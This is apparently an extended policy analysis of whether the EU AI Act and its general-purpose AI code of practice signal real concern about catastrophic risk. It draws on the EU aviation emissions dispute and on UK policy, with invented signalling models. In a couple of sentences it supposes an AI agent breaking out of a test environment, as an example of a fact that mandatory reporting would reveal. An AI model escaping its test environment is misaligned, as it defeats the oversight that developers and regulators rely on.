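|---|---|---|
| Protecting a model's weights from theft | Hardly | A thief needs only one unprotected copy |
| Choosing training data | Only by training a second model | Everything the model learns goes wherever it is sold |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Hardly | The results are true of the model everywhere |
| Deciding who in the company answers for risk | Hardly | The same managers run the whole company |
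| Refusing certain requests, or watermarking text | Often | The company can use different settings for European users |
| Release dates and features | Easily | The company can block users by country |
| Reports to the AI Office | Easily | Nobody else has to receive them |

Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for cases where a company must change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two versions side by side, which is expensive. Training data is the clearest case. This may explain why some developers dislike the EU's copyright rules so much, since a model trained without certain material to comply with those rules also lacks it outside the EU.

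A company would also find it difficult to manage risk differently in Europe and America, since it could hardly have a separate board for each. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies that sign the code must decide who oversees large-scale risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk among employees.

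The practices a company can't vary by country mostly give it information and protection. It can still choose what to do with that information in each market. If Harbor's tests showed that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, European law could keep the model off the European market, but Harbor could legally release it in the United States the same day. The release would embarrass Harbor, and American lawyers could use the test results against it in court. Those pressures would come from American customers and courts, although Harbor might have run the tests because of EU rules.

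Companies have become more willing to run their European business differently when they dislike an EU rule. Apple opened the iPhone to rival app stores in the EU in 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, but didn't offer American users the same choice. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes American firms that challenged EU laws in court, redesigned only their European services or made separate products for Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected companies to treat Europe separately under much of the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act because of what it costs to offer different versions of a product.

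### Who signed the code of practice

Companies began signing the code of practice in the summer of 2025, and the Commission announced 26 of the first signatories on 1 August (Kroet, 2025). The list has since changed, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

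| Response | Frontier developers and other large companies |
|---|---|
| Signed every chapter | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |

xAI's choice is revealing. The company said that one part of the Act and the code promotes AI safety but that other parts are "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions overreach (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks, which is the part that matters most for a signal about catastrophe, and refused the others. That may mean the safety chapter asked for little that xAI wasn't already prepared to do.

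Google also warned of unintended consequences when it signed, and TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed at all.

Companies may have signed the EU code of practice for reasons other than agreement with the EU's aims. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If that accusation is right, the EU has real influence over these developers, but its influence may be much smaller if they signed because the code was easy to meet.

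### Did the code change what companies do about safety?

The code requires signatories to write a safety and security framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The leading developers already had one. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did so in February 2025, and xAI published a draft.

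The final code didn't appear until July 2025, so it can't have directly caused any of these frameworks. Some of the companies may have been trying to influence the coming European rules, since the European Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023. But Meta wrote a framework and then refused to sign the code, which is evidence against giving the EU much of the credit.

Later changes are better evidence of the code's effect. The code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four large-scale risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning using AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Most developers already tested for weapons and cyberattacks, but fewer tested for manipulation, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the main risks in its framework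 in April 2025. In September, two months after the code appeared, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework.

Google had just signed a code that required it to assess the risk of manipulation, so the timing suggests European influence. But Google DeepMind had been studying manipulation for years and might have added the risk to its framework anyway. The framework applies to Google's models wherever it sells them, so if the code did prompt the change, it is a small example of the de facto effect in the area of catastrophic risk.

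In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI explained how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the EU's GPAI Code (Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company can write such an explanation by describing its existing practices in the code's terms. Showing that the code changed OpenAI's conduct would require identifying a test, safeguard or delay that the company would not have adopted without it.

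Outsiders may never see some of the best evidence. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. If OpenAI postponed a model worldwide because of the AI Office's questions, that would be a major success for the Act, but officials in Beijing might never learn that the EU had caused the delay.

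There is also no good comparison group. Even Meta, which refused to sign the code, has the same duties under the Act. California's law requires many of the same things of the same companies. A developer that reports incidents more carefully in 2026 than in 2024 could be responding to the EU's rules, California's, its insurers or its own bad experiences.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022

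In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the Act. They thought companies were most likely to comply worldwide with the rules for high-risk systems, and estimated that these systems made up 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. Their examples included medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology. They expected less effect on credit scoring and government systems, because companies often build these for a single region.

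Most of that prediction remains untested because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Some companies may already be preparing, since Risk Management Magazine's *What Risk Managers Need to Know About the EU AI Act* (2026) estimates that most will need 12 to 24 months.

Their comments on foundation models have held up well. They noted that legislators might add special duties for these models, which the Commission's proposal did not include. They also suggested that developers might build models to meet certain EU requirements by default, so that customers could use them in European products without trouble.

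They gave only a modest chance that companies would label AI-generated content worldwide because of the Act. This now looks more likely. Anthropic announced that future Claude models will watermark the text they generate to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Readers won't notice the watermark, but Anthropic plans to offer software that detects it. Google and Meta said in July 2026 that they would adopt and develop transparency and watermarking tools. Meta also said it would work with the AI Office, although it had refused the code. If Anthropic watermarks text for all its customers, as the announcement seems to imply, an EU rule will have changed a leading model for people who have no connection with Europe. However, the rule is meant to reduce deception and does very little to prevent a catastrophe.

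In a Thomson Reuters Foundation sample of almost 3,000 companies worldwide, nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures are based outside the EU. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) says these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but being based elsewhere doesn't exempt them, since the Act covers any company that sells AI in the EU. The finding shows that companies outside the EU pay attention to the Act, but a company can mention it without changing its products. Most companies in such a large sample also use AI rather than build frontier models.

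### Governments that learn from one another

The de jure half of the 2022 forecast has a mixed record. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's trading partners to copy some of the Act, and thought China was more likely to do so than the United States. South Korea passed a general AI law with a category for the most capable systems. China has developed its own safety framework, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes. There is interest in India in the Act's risk categories and human oversight requirements. Some civil society groups in South Africa warn against following European digital rules uncritically.

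The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that gaps in the AI Act make it a poor model for other countries. It examined nine ways people could deliberately use AI to cause harm. The Act thoroughly covered only one, surveillance and oppression by governments. Four had no direct coverage, including biological and chemical weapons and AI systems deliberately built to be destructive. EU legislators left some of these gaps because other European laws already dealt with the harm. A country that copied only the Act wouldn't get those other laws.

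This criticism is a little harsh for frontier models. The Act's general duty to reduce large-scale risks covers biological weapons, and the code names them. But much of the detail is in the code, so a government that copied only the Act's text would miss it.

Crum offers a different account of how such rules spread, drawing on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. In this account, each government faces a problem it doesn't fully understand, tries its own approach, watches what happens elsewhere and copies what seems useful, and no government sets the standard for everyone. The AI Act is one experiment among several, and the EU can expect to learn as much from other governments as they learn from it.

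Crum gives several reasons to expect this for AI. Privacy was an old concern with established laws, while many of AI's risks are new and uncertain. Companies may also want some regulation, because customers won't trust their products without it. The Act is largely procedural and leaves much for officials and companies to work out later. Crum also doubts that a few giants will dominate AI as they dominate the internet. That last reason is weak for frontier models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. With so few developers to influence, the EU should find a de facto effect easier to achieve.

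The early political signs also favoured Crum's account. In February 2025 all the EU's members and China supported a statement at the Paris AI summit that covered many of the same concerns as the Act but didn't name it as an inspiration. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Crum wrote in 2025 that it was too soon to measure the Act's effect on other countries, and treated the two theories as points on a spectrum.

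The history of frontier rules fits the experimentalist account better than the Brussels effect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government above a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold one-tenth as high that December, but California and South Korea later chose the American figure. Safety frameworks began with developers in California and passed through the Seoul summit. They reached the EU's code in 2025, and the EU added legal force to what developers were already doing.

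A company can abandon a voluntary safety framework when a competitor gets ahead, but abandoning one that EU law requires would put its European business at risk. The EU may therefore influence developers most by keeping them from becoming less careful. Outsiders would find this influence very hard to detect, because they would need to know what a company would have done without the law.

### When the strongest model is not for sale

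All of the EU's influence depends on developers wanting to sell in Europe, but a developer may choose not to sell its best model generally. In 2026 Anthropic kept its best model, Mythos, off general sale and gave access to selected organisations. Mythos was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic offered access to the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The AI Office couldn't demand access until its enforcement powers began in August, so before then Anthropic decided which European bodies could examine the model.

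ENISA's role is to support the Commission's cybersecurity work, not to regulate. It could use a model like Mythos to look for weaknesses that Europeans need to repair, but such access doesn't give the EU a say in whether the model is safe enough to exist or who else may use it.

The AI Office's new powers only partly solve the problem, because a developer can probably avoid the Act's duties for a restricted model by barring its use in Europe. Europeans would then also be unable to use the model to find weaknesses in their own software, while attackers elsewhere might eventually obtain a similar one.

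Strict rules could make this more common. A developer with a powerful model might prefer to use it privately, or sell it only at home, if a European launch meant showing officials its weights and test results. Mythos isn't an example of that, because Anthropic restricted it in America too. The company's decision to hold back a dangerous model was what a concerned European government would want from a leading developer, but there is little sign that European law prompted it.

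## What does a rule that burdens other countries' companies reveal?

Suppose the EU charged every American developer €100 million a year to sell a frontier model in Europe. Even a government with no interest in safety might be glad to pass that law, because it would raise money from foreign companies. The AI Act charges no such fee, but its heaviest obligations fall mainly on American companies. So officials in other countries have to work out who is sending the signal, what it is about and who pays for it.

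### How much of the cost returns to the regulator?

A burden on a foreign company affects the regulating government only if it reaches people that government cares about. Some of it usually does. The company may raise its European prices or delay its products, and its home government may retaliate. Companies sometimes pass on more than a rule costs them. When the EU began to charge airlines for carbon emissions in 2012, Ryanair charged each passenger €0.25 to cover a cost of €0.13, according to Sandbag's *Aviation and the EU ETS 2012* (2013).

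The invented model can include these effects. A government with 2% of the world's frontier capability has a race cost of only 0.2, so both the concerned type, with a benefit of 7, and the unconcerned type, with a benefit of 1, regulate. If another country might retaliate, and the expected loss is 2, the unconcerned government no longer regulates. But if the law also hampers foreign competitors, and local companies gain 2 as a result, the unconcerned government regulates despite the possible retaliation.

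| What the model includes | Concerned government | Unconcerned government | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race cost only | Regulates (7 against 0.2) | Regulates (1 against 0.2) | Nothing |
| Race cost and retaliation | Regulates (7 against 2.2) | Does not regulate (1 against 2.2) | The government's type |
| Race cost, retaliation and a gain to local companies | Regulates (9 against 2.2) | Regulates (3 against 2.2) | Nothing |

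The second row describes a costly signal from a government with no lead in AI. The signal is fragile because the unconcerned government would also regulate if the local gain were 1.2 or more. Retaliation could restore the signal. If foreign governments suspected protectionism and the expected loss rose to 4, the unconcerned government would not regulate even with a local gain of 2.

A rival often can't tell whether local companies gain from the law. Suppose it initially puts the probability that the government is concerned at 0.5, and thinks half of unconcerned governments would gain enough to pass the law. If concerned governments always regulate, the law raises that probability to 0.67, a modest change for a law that might have been very costly.

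An expected loss of 2 could mean a one-in-two chance of losing 4 or a one-in-five chance of losing 10. The concerned government keeps its law if the penalty is 4, because 7 is more than 4.2, but even it gives way if the penalty is 10. Retreating under heavy pressure therefore doesn't prove that a government never cared.

A government that doesn't care about AI safety can still pass a law, take credit for it and drop it at the first serious threat, as long as it can withdraw the law before any penalty takes effect. In that case, keeping the law after a threat is much better evidence of concern than passing it, which reveals very little.

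### Which goal does the law serve?

Governments accept expensive laws for many reasons, so even an expensive law may be weak evidence that a government fears catastrophe. Yoder calls this problem issue ambiguity. An observer doesn't know what another state wants on an issue or how much the state cares about that issue compared with others, which Yoder likens to an equation with more than one unknown.

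Yoder gives the example of China's push for control of the South China Sea. China might want natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or territory that it considers part of its national identity. The United States has much more at stake if the motive is military power or shipping than if it is resources or identity, but China's conduct might look the same in each case. A state with threatening aims also has reason to give a harmless explanation. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany presented its expansion as reuniting ethnic Germans.

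European legislators might regulate American developers because they fear a catastrophe, want to help Mistral, want European publishers to be paid, or hope to depend less on American technology. The majority that passes a law may not share a motive. But all of its members have reason to talk about safety, because foreign governments find that goal harder to attack than protecting a local company.

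Different audiences also interpret the law differently. American officials see a burden on their own industry and may suspect protectionism. Chinese officials have less reason to resent the law, but they might value it mainly because it slows American companies, regardless of what it shows about Europe's fears.

Research is mixed on how much harm such uncertainty does. Yoder cites Kyle Haynes's *A Question of Costliness* (2019) as a formal demonstration that uncertainty about several issues impedes reassurance. Haynes adds, in summarizing the paper, that this uncertainty can also allow cooperation in a wider range of conditions. Both could be true, because an observer who can't tell what an act is about learns less from a friendly act but also has less reason to treat an unfriendly one as proof of hostility.

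Haynes and Yoder's *Offsetting Uncertainty* examines cases in which the sender doesn't know what the observer will regard as cooperative. It finds that this uncertainty encourages honest behaviour, presumably because it is hard to fake cooperation without knowing what the observer wants to see. The AI Act fits this description fairly well. EU negotiators worked on it while President Biden was introducing reporting rules for American developers, and the next administration objected to European regulation. They could hardly have designed the Act to please Washington, so it is somewhat better evidence of what they wanted, though that may have been to help European industry.

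### How to tell safety from protection

A law's design can make some motives for it less likely. If the law places equal duties on local companies, they gain less from it. If equal treatment cut the local gain in the model from 2 to 0.5, the unconcerned government's total benefit would be 1.5, which is less than its cost of 2.2, so it would not regulate.

A rule can impose the same duties on every company and still favour local ones. For example, a legislature could set a threshold just above the largest local model. The AI Act's threshold did not cover Mistral at first, but two of its models now appear to exceed it, so observers can compare how the AI Office treats Mistral and OpenAI.

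The content of the duties also matters. A requirement to store data in Europe would bring business to European data centres, and a requirement to pay for news articles would bring money to European publishers. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen gives Europeans little benefit beyond protection from pathogens. The testing is an expense for foreign competitors, but a European developer that reached the frontier would face the same expense.

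The conditions for getting relief from the rule are also evidence of the government's motives. A protectionist government would be tempted to grant relief in return for local jobs or investment, while one worried about catastrophe would grant it for good evidence of safety, including tests the developer had already run to comply with Californian law.

Concessions are also informative because, as Yoder explains, states in open disputes often reveal which issues matter most to them by giving way on others. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. The EU could offer to relax its copyright rules for AI developers if Washington stopped opposing the safety rules. European publishers would lose protections they value, and American officials would learn which rules Brussels cared about more.

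That method works less well when a government wants to hide its aims. A protectionist EU could give up copyright and keep whichever safety duties hurt American companies most. It would find it harder to fake a willingness to keep a law under threat, because it would risk the penalty. The Commission is preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. If Washington responded with tariffs, the EU would have to decide whether to keep the safety rules despite them. It faced a similar decision in 2012 over a climate law that applied to foreign airlines.

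### The EU's charge on foreign airlines

The EU's Emissions Trading System limits the total carbon dioxide that certain industries may emit. Companies must hand over one allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can buy and sell allowances. In 2008 the EU decided to include aviation from the start of 2012. With a few exceptions, the law covered every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport, whatever the airline's nationality.

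The EU's emissions trading scheme also counted the whole flight, so an American airline flying from Los Angeles to Paris needed allowances for the fuel it burned over Canada and the Atlantic as well as over France. The airlines received most of their allowances free, and *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions* (Vihma and van Asselt, 2014) put the extra cost at one or two euros per passenger on an overseas flight.

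American airlines challenged the law and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) reasoned that an aircraft at a European airport is within EU territory, and that an airline chooses whether to fly there. The EU could therefore make compliance with its environmental rules a condition of using those airports, even though part of the pollution occurred elsewhere. The AI Act rests on similar reasoning about access to European customers.

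Several features of the airline law suggested that its purpose was to protect the climate. European and foreign airlines had the same duties. The EU promised to withdraw the law if governments agreed on a global measure through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. It could also exempt countries that had their own plans to cut aviation emissions.

Opponents attributed other motives to it. In *Law Prohibits Unfair EU Taxation of U.S. Aviation*, the American congressman Tom Petri called the charge a tax and said that the age of "European imperialism" was over. The Court of Justice had already rejected the claim that the scheme was a tax on fuel, noting that the scheme was not meant to raise revenue and that an airline could even profit by selling spare allowances. The judgment settled the question in European law but did little to persuade governments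 that objected to Europe's reach.

### Threats and retreat

China told its airlines in February 2012 not to comply. FlightGlobal reported that about 25 countries, including China and the United States, met in Moscow later that month to plan joint action. The countries listed countermeasures that included charges on European airlines, legal action at the World Trade Organization and a halt to talks on new flying rights, according to Vihma and van Asselt. India also told its airlines not to take part without permission, and Russia denied Finnair new flight permits.

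The most expensive threat was to Airbus orders with a combined list price of $12 billion. A company spokesman said the Chinese government was refusing to approve orders for 35 aircraft and that another 10 were at risk, according to Eco-Business' *Airbus says China blocking orders over EU scheme*. Vihma and van Asselt caution that large aircraft deals stall for many reasons, and that Airbus itself encouraged fears of a trade war.

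The U.S. Congress responded with the *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012), which required the secretary of transportation to bar American airlines from the scheme if that was in the public interest. It also required officials to take other steps to keep the airlines from losing money because of the scheme. The Senate passed the bill in September 2012.

Some economists thought the EU could resist. VoxEU's *Should EU suspend its airline emissions charge* pointed out that the Chinese orders were worth only several billion euros, while the EU had imported €292 billion of goods from China in 2011. The EU therefore had plenty of ways to retaliate. But the threatened losses fell heavily on a few influential countries. France and Germany worried about Airbus, and Britain worried about London's position as a hub for transatlantic flights. French president François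 Hollande raised the problem with the president of the Commission.

On 12 November 2012 the EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, proposed "stopping the clock for one year" on flights to and from countries outside the EU. She cited progress toward a global agreement, according to BBC News' *EU suspends extension of plane emissions trading rules*. The US House of Representatives passed the American bill the next day, and President Obama signed it on 27 November. About two weeks after the EU's announcement, China Eastern Airlines ordered 60 Airbus aircraft.

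*Is China dictating Europe's climate policy?*, an article from the campaign group Transport & Environment, cites a letter to China in which Fabrice Brégier, a senior Airbus executive, wrote that their "joint efforts" had protected Chinese airlines from an unfair burden. Airbus had an obvious reason to exaggerate its influence to a customer.

### What observers could infer

The official reason for the retreat has some support. Before the suspension, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution* described the EU law as the only measure that had pushed ICAO to act. The EU had always said it would give way to a global deal. On this account, the EU threatened to act alone, got serious negotiations and then relaxed the threat.

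Later events make this account less convincing. ICAO's 2013 assembly agreed only to negotiate a global measure, and members responsible for more than 85% of air transport, including the EU, attached reservations. The assembly also voted 97 to 39 that countries should not include each other's airlines in such schemes without agreement. The Commission then proposed to charge only for the part of each flight in European airspace, which would have answered the main objection to the law's reach. Germany, France, Britain and others rejected even that. Fear of retaliation seems to explain their decision better than their stated reason, which was to help the ICAO talks.

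ICAO's 2016 agreement, called CORSIA, was also much weaker than the European law. It has airlines offset emissions above a baseline by buying credits from environmental projects. Brazzola (2026), in *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, puts the price of these credits at about $10 to $22 a tonne, compared with €66 to €93 for a European allowance.

The EU stopped charging for most foreign airlines' flights but went on charging its own airlines, so its retreat didn't show indifference to the climate. A government that mainly wanted to help its own airlines would have done the opposite. The suspended scheme covered 84 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2012 instead of the planned 210 million, and Sandbag attributes 75 million of the 84 million to EU airlines. By Brazzola's account, the charge now adds about €7 to the price of an average flight within Europe. Observers could reasonably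 conclude that the EU would pay for climate policy at home but wouldn't risk Airbus orders to apply it abroad.

Foreign officials could also conclude that pressure works. Vihma and van Asselt write that the EU already had a reputation for giving in during international negotiations, and they warn that other powers might test it again. That reputation invites threats, and it may lead foreign officials to discount new EU laws because they expect the EU to withdraw them. They would therefore learn more if the EU refused to withdraw one.

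The EU has never resumed requiring emissions allowances for long-haul flights, and the suspension runs until the end of 2026, according to GreenAir News. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to cover flights from Europe to destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, beginning in 2029. Airlines would need allowances for a flight from Paris to Dubai but not for one from Paris to New York, according to T&E's *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights*. T&E estimates that including all departing flights would have raised another €4.2 billion.

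How far this proposal reaches reveals more than the fact that the Commission made it. Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* explains that EU law obliged the Commission to propose an extension if it judged CORSIA too weak. But the law let the Commission decide how far to extend the scheme. Brazzola notes that the chosen distance stops short of the United States and China, where the geopolitical repercussions would be most severe. Fourteen years after the first dispute, the Commission still seemed unwilling to challenge the two countries that had done most to defeat it.

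Weaker opponents have objected anyway. ICAO (2026) criticised the proposal on the day the Commission published it. *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency* (Lampert, 2026) reports that in November Saudi Arabia, with support from Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, urged ICAO's members to treat CORSIA as the only scheme for international flights.

Gulf governments also have some reason to suspect protectionism. A nonstop flight from Paris to Singapore would be exempt, but a passenger who changed planes in Dubai would first take a flight that needed allowances. The boundary could therefore help European airlines compete with Gulf ones, even if the Commission drew it only to avoid a dispute with Washington and Beijing.

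When the EU exempted most foreign airlines' flights, it still had a large industry of its own to regulate. If it exempted foreign developers in a dispute over AI, it would have little left to regulate except Mistral, so foreign officials could treat that concession as abandoning the policy.

### What a developer's compliance reveals

Companies also reveal something about themselves when they obey a foreign law, though often only that they want to keep their customers and avoid fines. Sandbag reports that 89% of airlines and other operators complied with the emissions scheme in its first year, even though much of the industry had opposed it.

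Companies' statements about a law can be just as hard to interpret. EasyJet and Ryanair once supported extending the emissions scheme to more flights, but Brazzola reports that they changed their position during the 2026 fuel crisis. Both fly mainly short routes, so their earlier support may have had as much to do with competition from long-haul airlines as with the climate.

Voluntary steps can reveal more if they are burdensome enough to the state taking them. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) models a state that decides whether to join an institution and a second state that then decides whether to cooperate with the first. A reliable state gains more from lasting cooperation. An unreliable state would join, win the other's cooperation and then break its promise, even though the institution would penalize it.

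Suppose a reliable state gains 5 from joining and cooperating, and an unreliable one gains 3 from joining and cheating. If entry requires giving up 4, only the reliable state is willing to join, so joining distinguishes the two. If entry requires giving up 2, unreliable states join too, at least some of the time. If it requires giving up 6, neither joins, and observers can't tell them apart.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models resembles such an institution. If signing is easy and brings lighter scrutiny, a careless developer will sign. If the code required so much that careful developers refused, no one could infer a developer's attitude to safety from its refusal. Meta's refusal to sign is ambiguous for this reason, since Meta had already published its own safety framework.

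A developer's voluntary actions would be better evidence of its attitude to safety than its compliance with rules. A company that told the AI Office about an escape nobody else had noticed would reveal more than one that answered a formal request. Applying an expensive European safeguard to American customers would also be informative, unless selling one version everywhere was cheaper.

### What the home government's response reveals

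A foreign law also forces the company's own government to respond. It can allow compliance, protest, or forbid compliance, and each choice reveals something about its priorities. But these choices are subject to issue ambiguity too. Vihma and van Asselt argue that governments fought over such a small charge mainly because they feared the precedent. If the EU could use its market to regulate aviation, it might do the same with shipping or put a carbon charge on imports.

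President Obama signed the 2012 law three months after his administration had adopted much stricter fuel-economy standards for American cars, so his signature was poor evidence that he was indifferent to the climate. American resistance to the AI Act is similarly weak evidence that Washington dismisses catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, so the US government is willing to restrain an American developer itself and may only object to Brussels doing so.

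A government's tolerance of a foreign rule could be more informative than its resistance. The AI Office can ask to examine a model's weights, which many American officials would consider a national security asset. Even a concerned government might refuse, to avoid losing control of the secret. Suppose a concerned government would allow access with probability 0.5 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with a 0.5 probability that the government is concerned should raise it to 0.71 if the government allows access, but lower it only to 0.38 if it refuses.

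These invented probabilities apply only if the home government has a free choice. If it gave way only because it needed a trade agreement with the EU, its tolerance would show how much it valued the agreement. The form of resistance also matters. China ordered its airlines not to comply, while the American law only let an official issue such an order, so the United States could still decide to tolerate the scheme.

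### Evidence that doesn't depend on the regulator's motive

Whatever the EU's motive, its law can bring facts to light. If OpenAI reports that an agent broke out of a test environment, even a purely protectionist motive for requiring the report would not affect whether it is true. Foreign officials can learn from it that current safeguards fail, even if they learn nothing about whether European legislators are sincere.

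The airline scheme produced information in the same way. Airlines had to report their emissions and have the figures verified, whether or not anyone trusted the EU's intentions. Sandbag could therefore show that 10 EU airlines accounted for 42% of the emissions covered in 2012.

The regulator's motive still affects which facts come out. A regulator that wanted to embarrass American companies could question them closely and leave Mistral alone. The resulting reports might all be accurate but still mislead readers about which companies were careless. Developers that expected hostile treatment might also disclose as little as the law allowed. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers around the world, which makes selective questioning less of a worry, although foreign officials may never see the replies.

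## What does the UK signal without a frontier AI law?

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI, so foreign officials have to judge its concern about catastrophe from its summits, promises, budgets and speeches. It also has less influence over developers than the EU, because its economy is about a fifth as large. Harbor, the imaginary Californian developer, earns €3 billion of its €20 billion turnover in the EU. If its British sales were proportionate to the size of the economy, it would earn about €600 million in the UK, or 3% of its turnover, and would be much more willing to give up that market than the European one.

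Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, is based in London. Parliament could regulate frontier research while it is under way there, and Britain would lose something if the laboratory left.

### Does Google DeepMind give Britain a race cost?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2021 Google ended years of talks about giving the laboratory more independence. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with California-based Google Brain, and the merged laboratory develops the Gemini models. Google owns the results and can decide how much of the work happens in London.

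If a British rule slowed Gemini, most of the resulting loss in the race with China would fall on the United States. Stanford HAI evidently treats Google's models as American, since it counted only one notable British model in 2025. Britain has more reason to worry that Google might move its researchers abroad, because the country would lose jobs, tax revenue and expertise. The government draws on that expertise. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reports that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

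The invented model can include this possible loss. Suppose Britain has 2% of the world's frontier capability, which gives it a race cost of 0.2, and would lose another 3 if Google moved the laboratory. If ministers thought a law had a 50% chance of causing the move, its expected cost would be 1.7. An unconcerned government, with a benefit of 1, would not regulate, but a concerned one, with a benefit of 7, would. If they thought the chance was 20%, the expected cost would be 0.8 and both governments would regulate.

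So a British law could be a costly signal even though the laboratory belongs to an American company. But the concerned government gets its benefit of 7 only if the law makes a catastrophe less likely. If Google continued the same research in California, the law would do little to reduce the danger, and even a concerned government might decide against it.

### What power does Britain have over work done in London?

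Parliament can regulate what companies do in Britain even if they never sell the result there. A British law could make Google DeepMind report a dangerous test carried out in London, admit inspectors or stop an experiment. The EU may not have this power over American developers, since lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model before its release.

One reason the government has given for not passing a frontier AI law is that Britain has already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made this claim at Labour's 2026 conference. Narayan argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. Narayan said there was no point in doing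 "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan had overstated the law. A developer can train a model in Britain if it owns the material or has a licence to use it. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but probably not a criminal charge.

Even if Narayan were right, these obstacles would reveal little about how much the government fears catastrophic risk, because copyright protects authors and publishers, and a shortage of electricity isn't a safety policy.

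Breese also describes a court case that shows the limits of British authority. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a developer of image generators, for copying its pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK. A safety law that applied only to training in the UK would likewise not cover a training run that researchers in London directed in an American data centre. Parliament could instead regulate the people who direct the run, but Google could then give that job to its staff in California.

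The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that most leading developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction. This limits what can be expected from a British law, but it is a poor reason to leave AI work in London unregulated.

### Bletchley and the promised bill

In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Foreign officials could infer that the British government took the danger seriously enough to build its diplomacy around it. Sunak had also invited China despite objections within the Conservative Party, which hurt him slightly politically.

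The summit also suited a government that wanted a prominent role in the world after leaving the EU. The declaration required nothing specific of its signatories, and Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate. A government witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that the government talked mostly about safety because it had done so much work on the summit and the new institute. The witness wished it would talk "with equal emphasis about safety and innovation".

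Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government then agreed with a parliamentary committee that Britain needed legislation specifically on AI. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that the government said it would soon consult on its proposals and would give the AI institute a legal basis. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill on public safety that officials were already drafting. By December 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill.

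Observers could conclude that ministers were never very concerned, or no longer were, but Donald Trump's return to office offers another explanation. Newspapers reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the new administration. Britain also wanted American investment, and in September 2025 American technology companies promised £31 billion, including £5 billion from Google. A few months later the US government suspended the accompanying technology agreement in a dispute over other matters, including Britain's tax on digital services.

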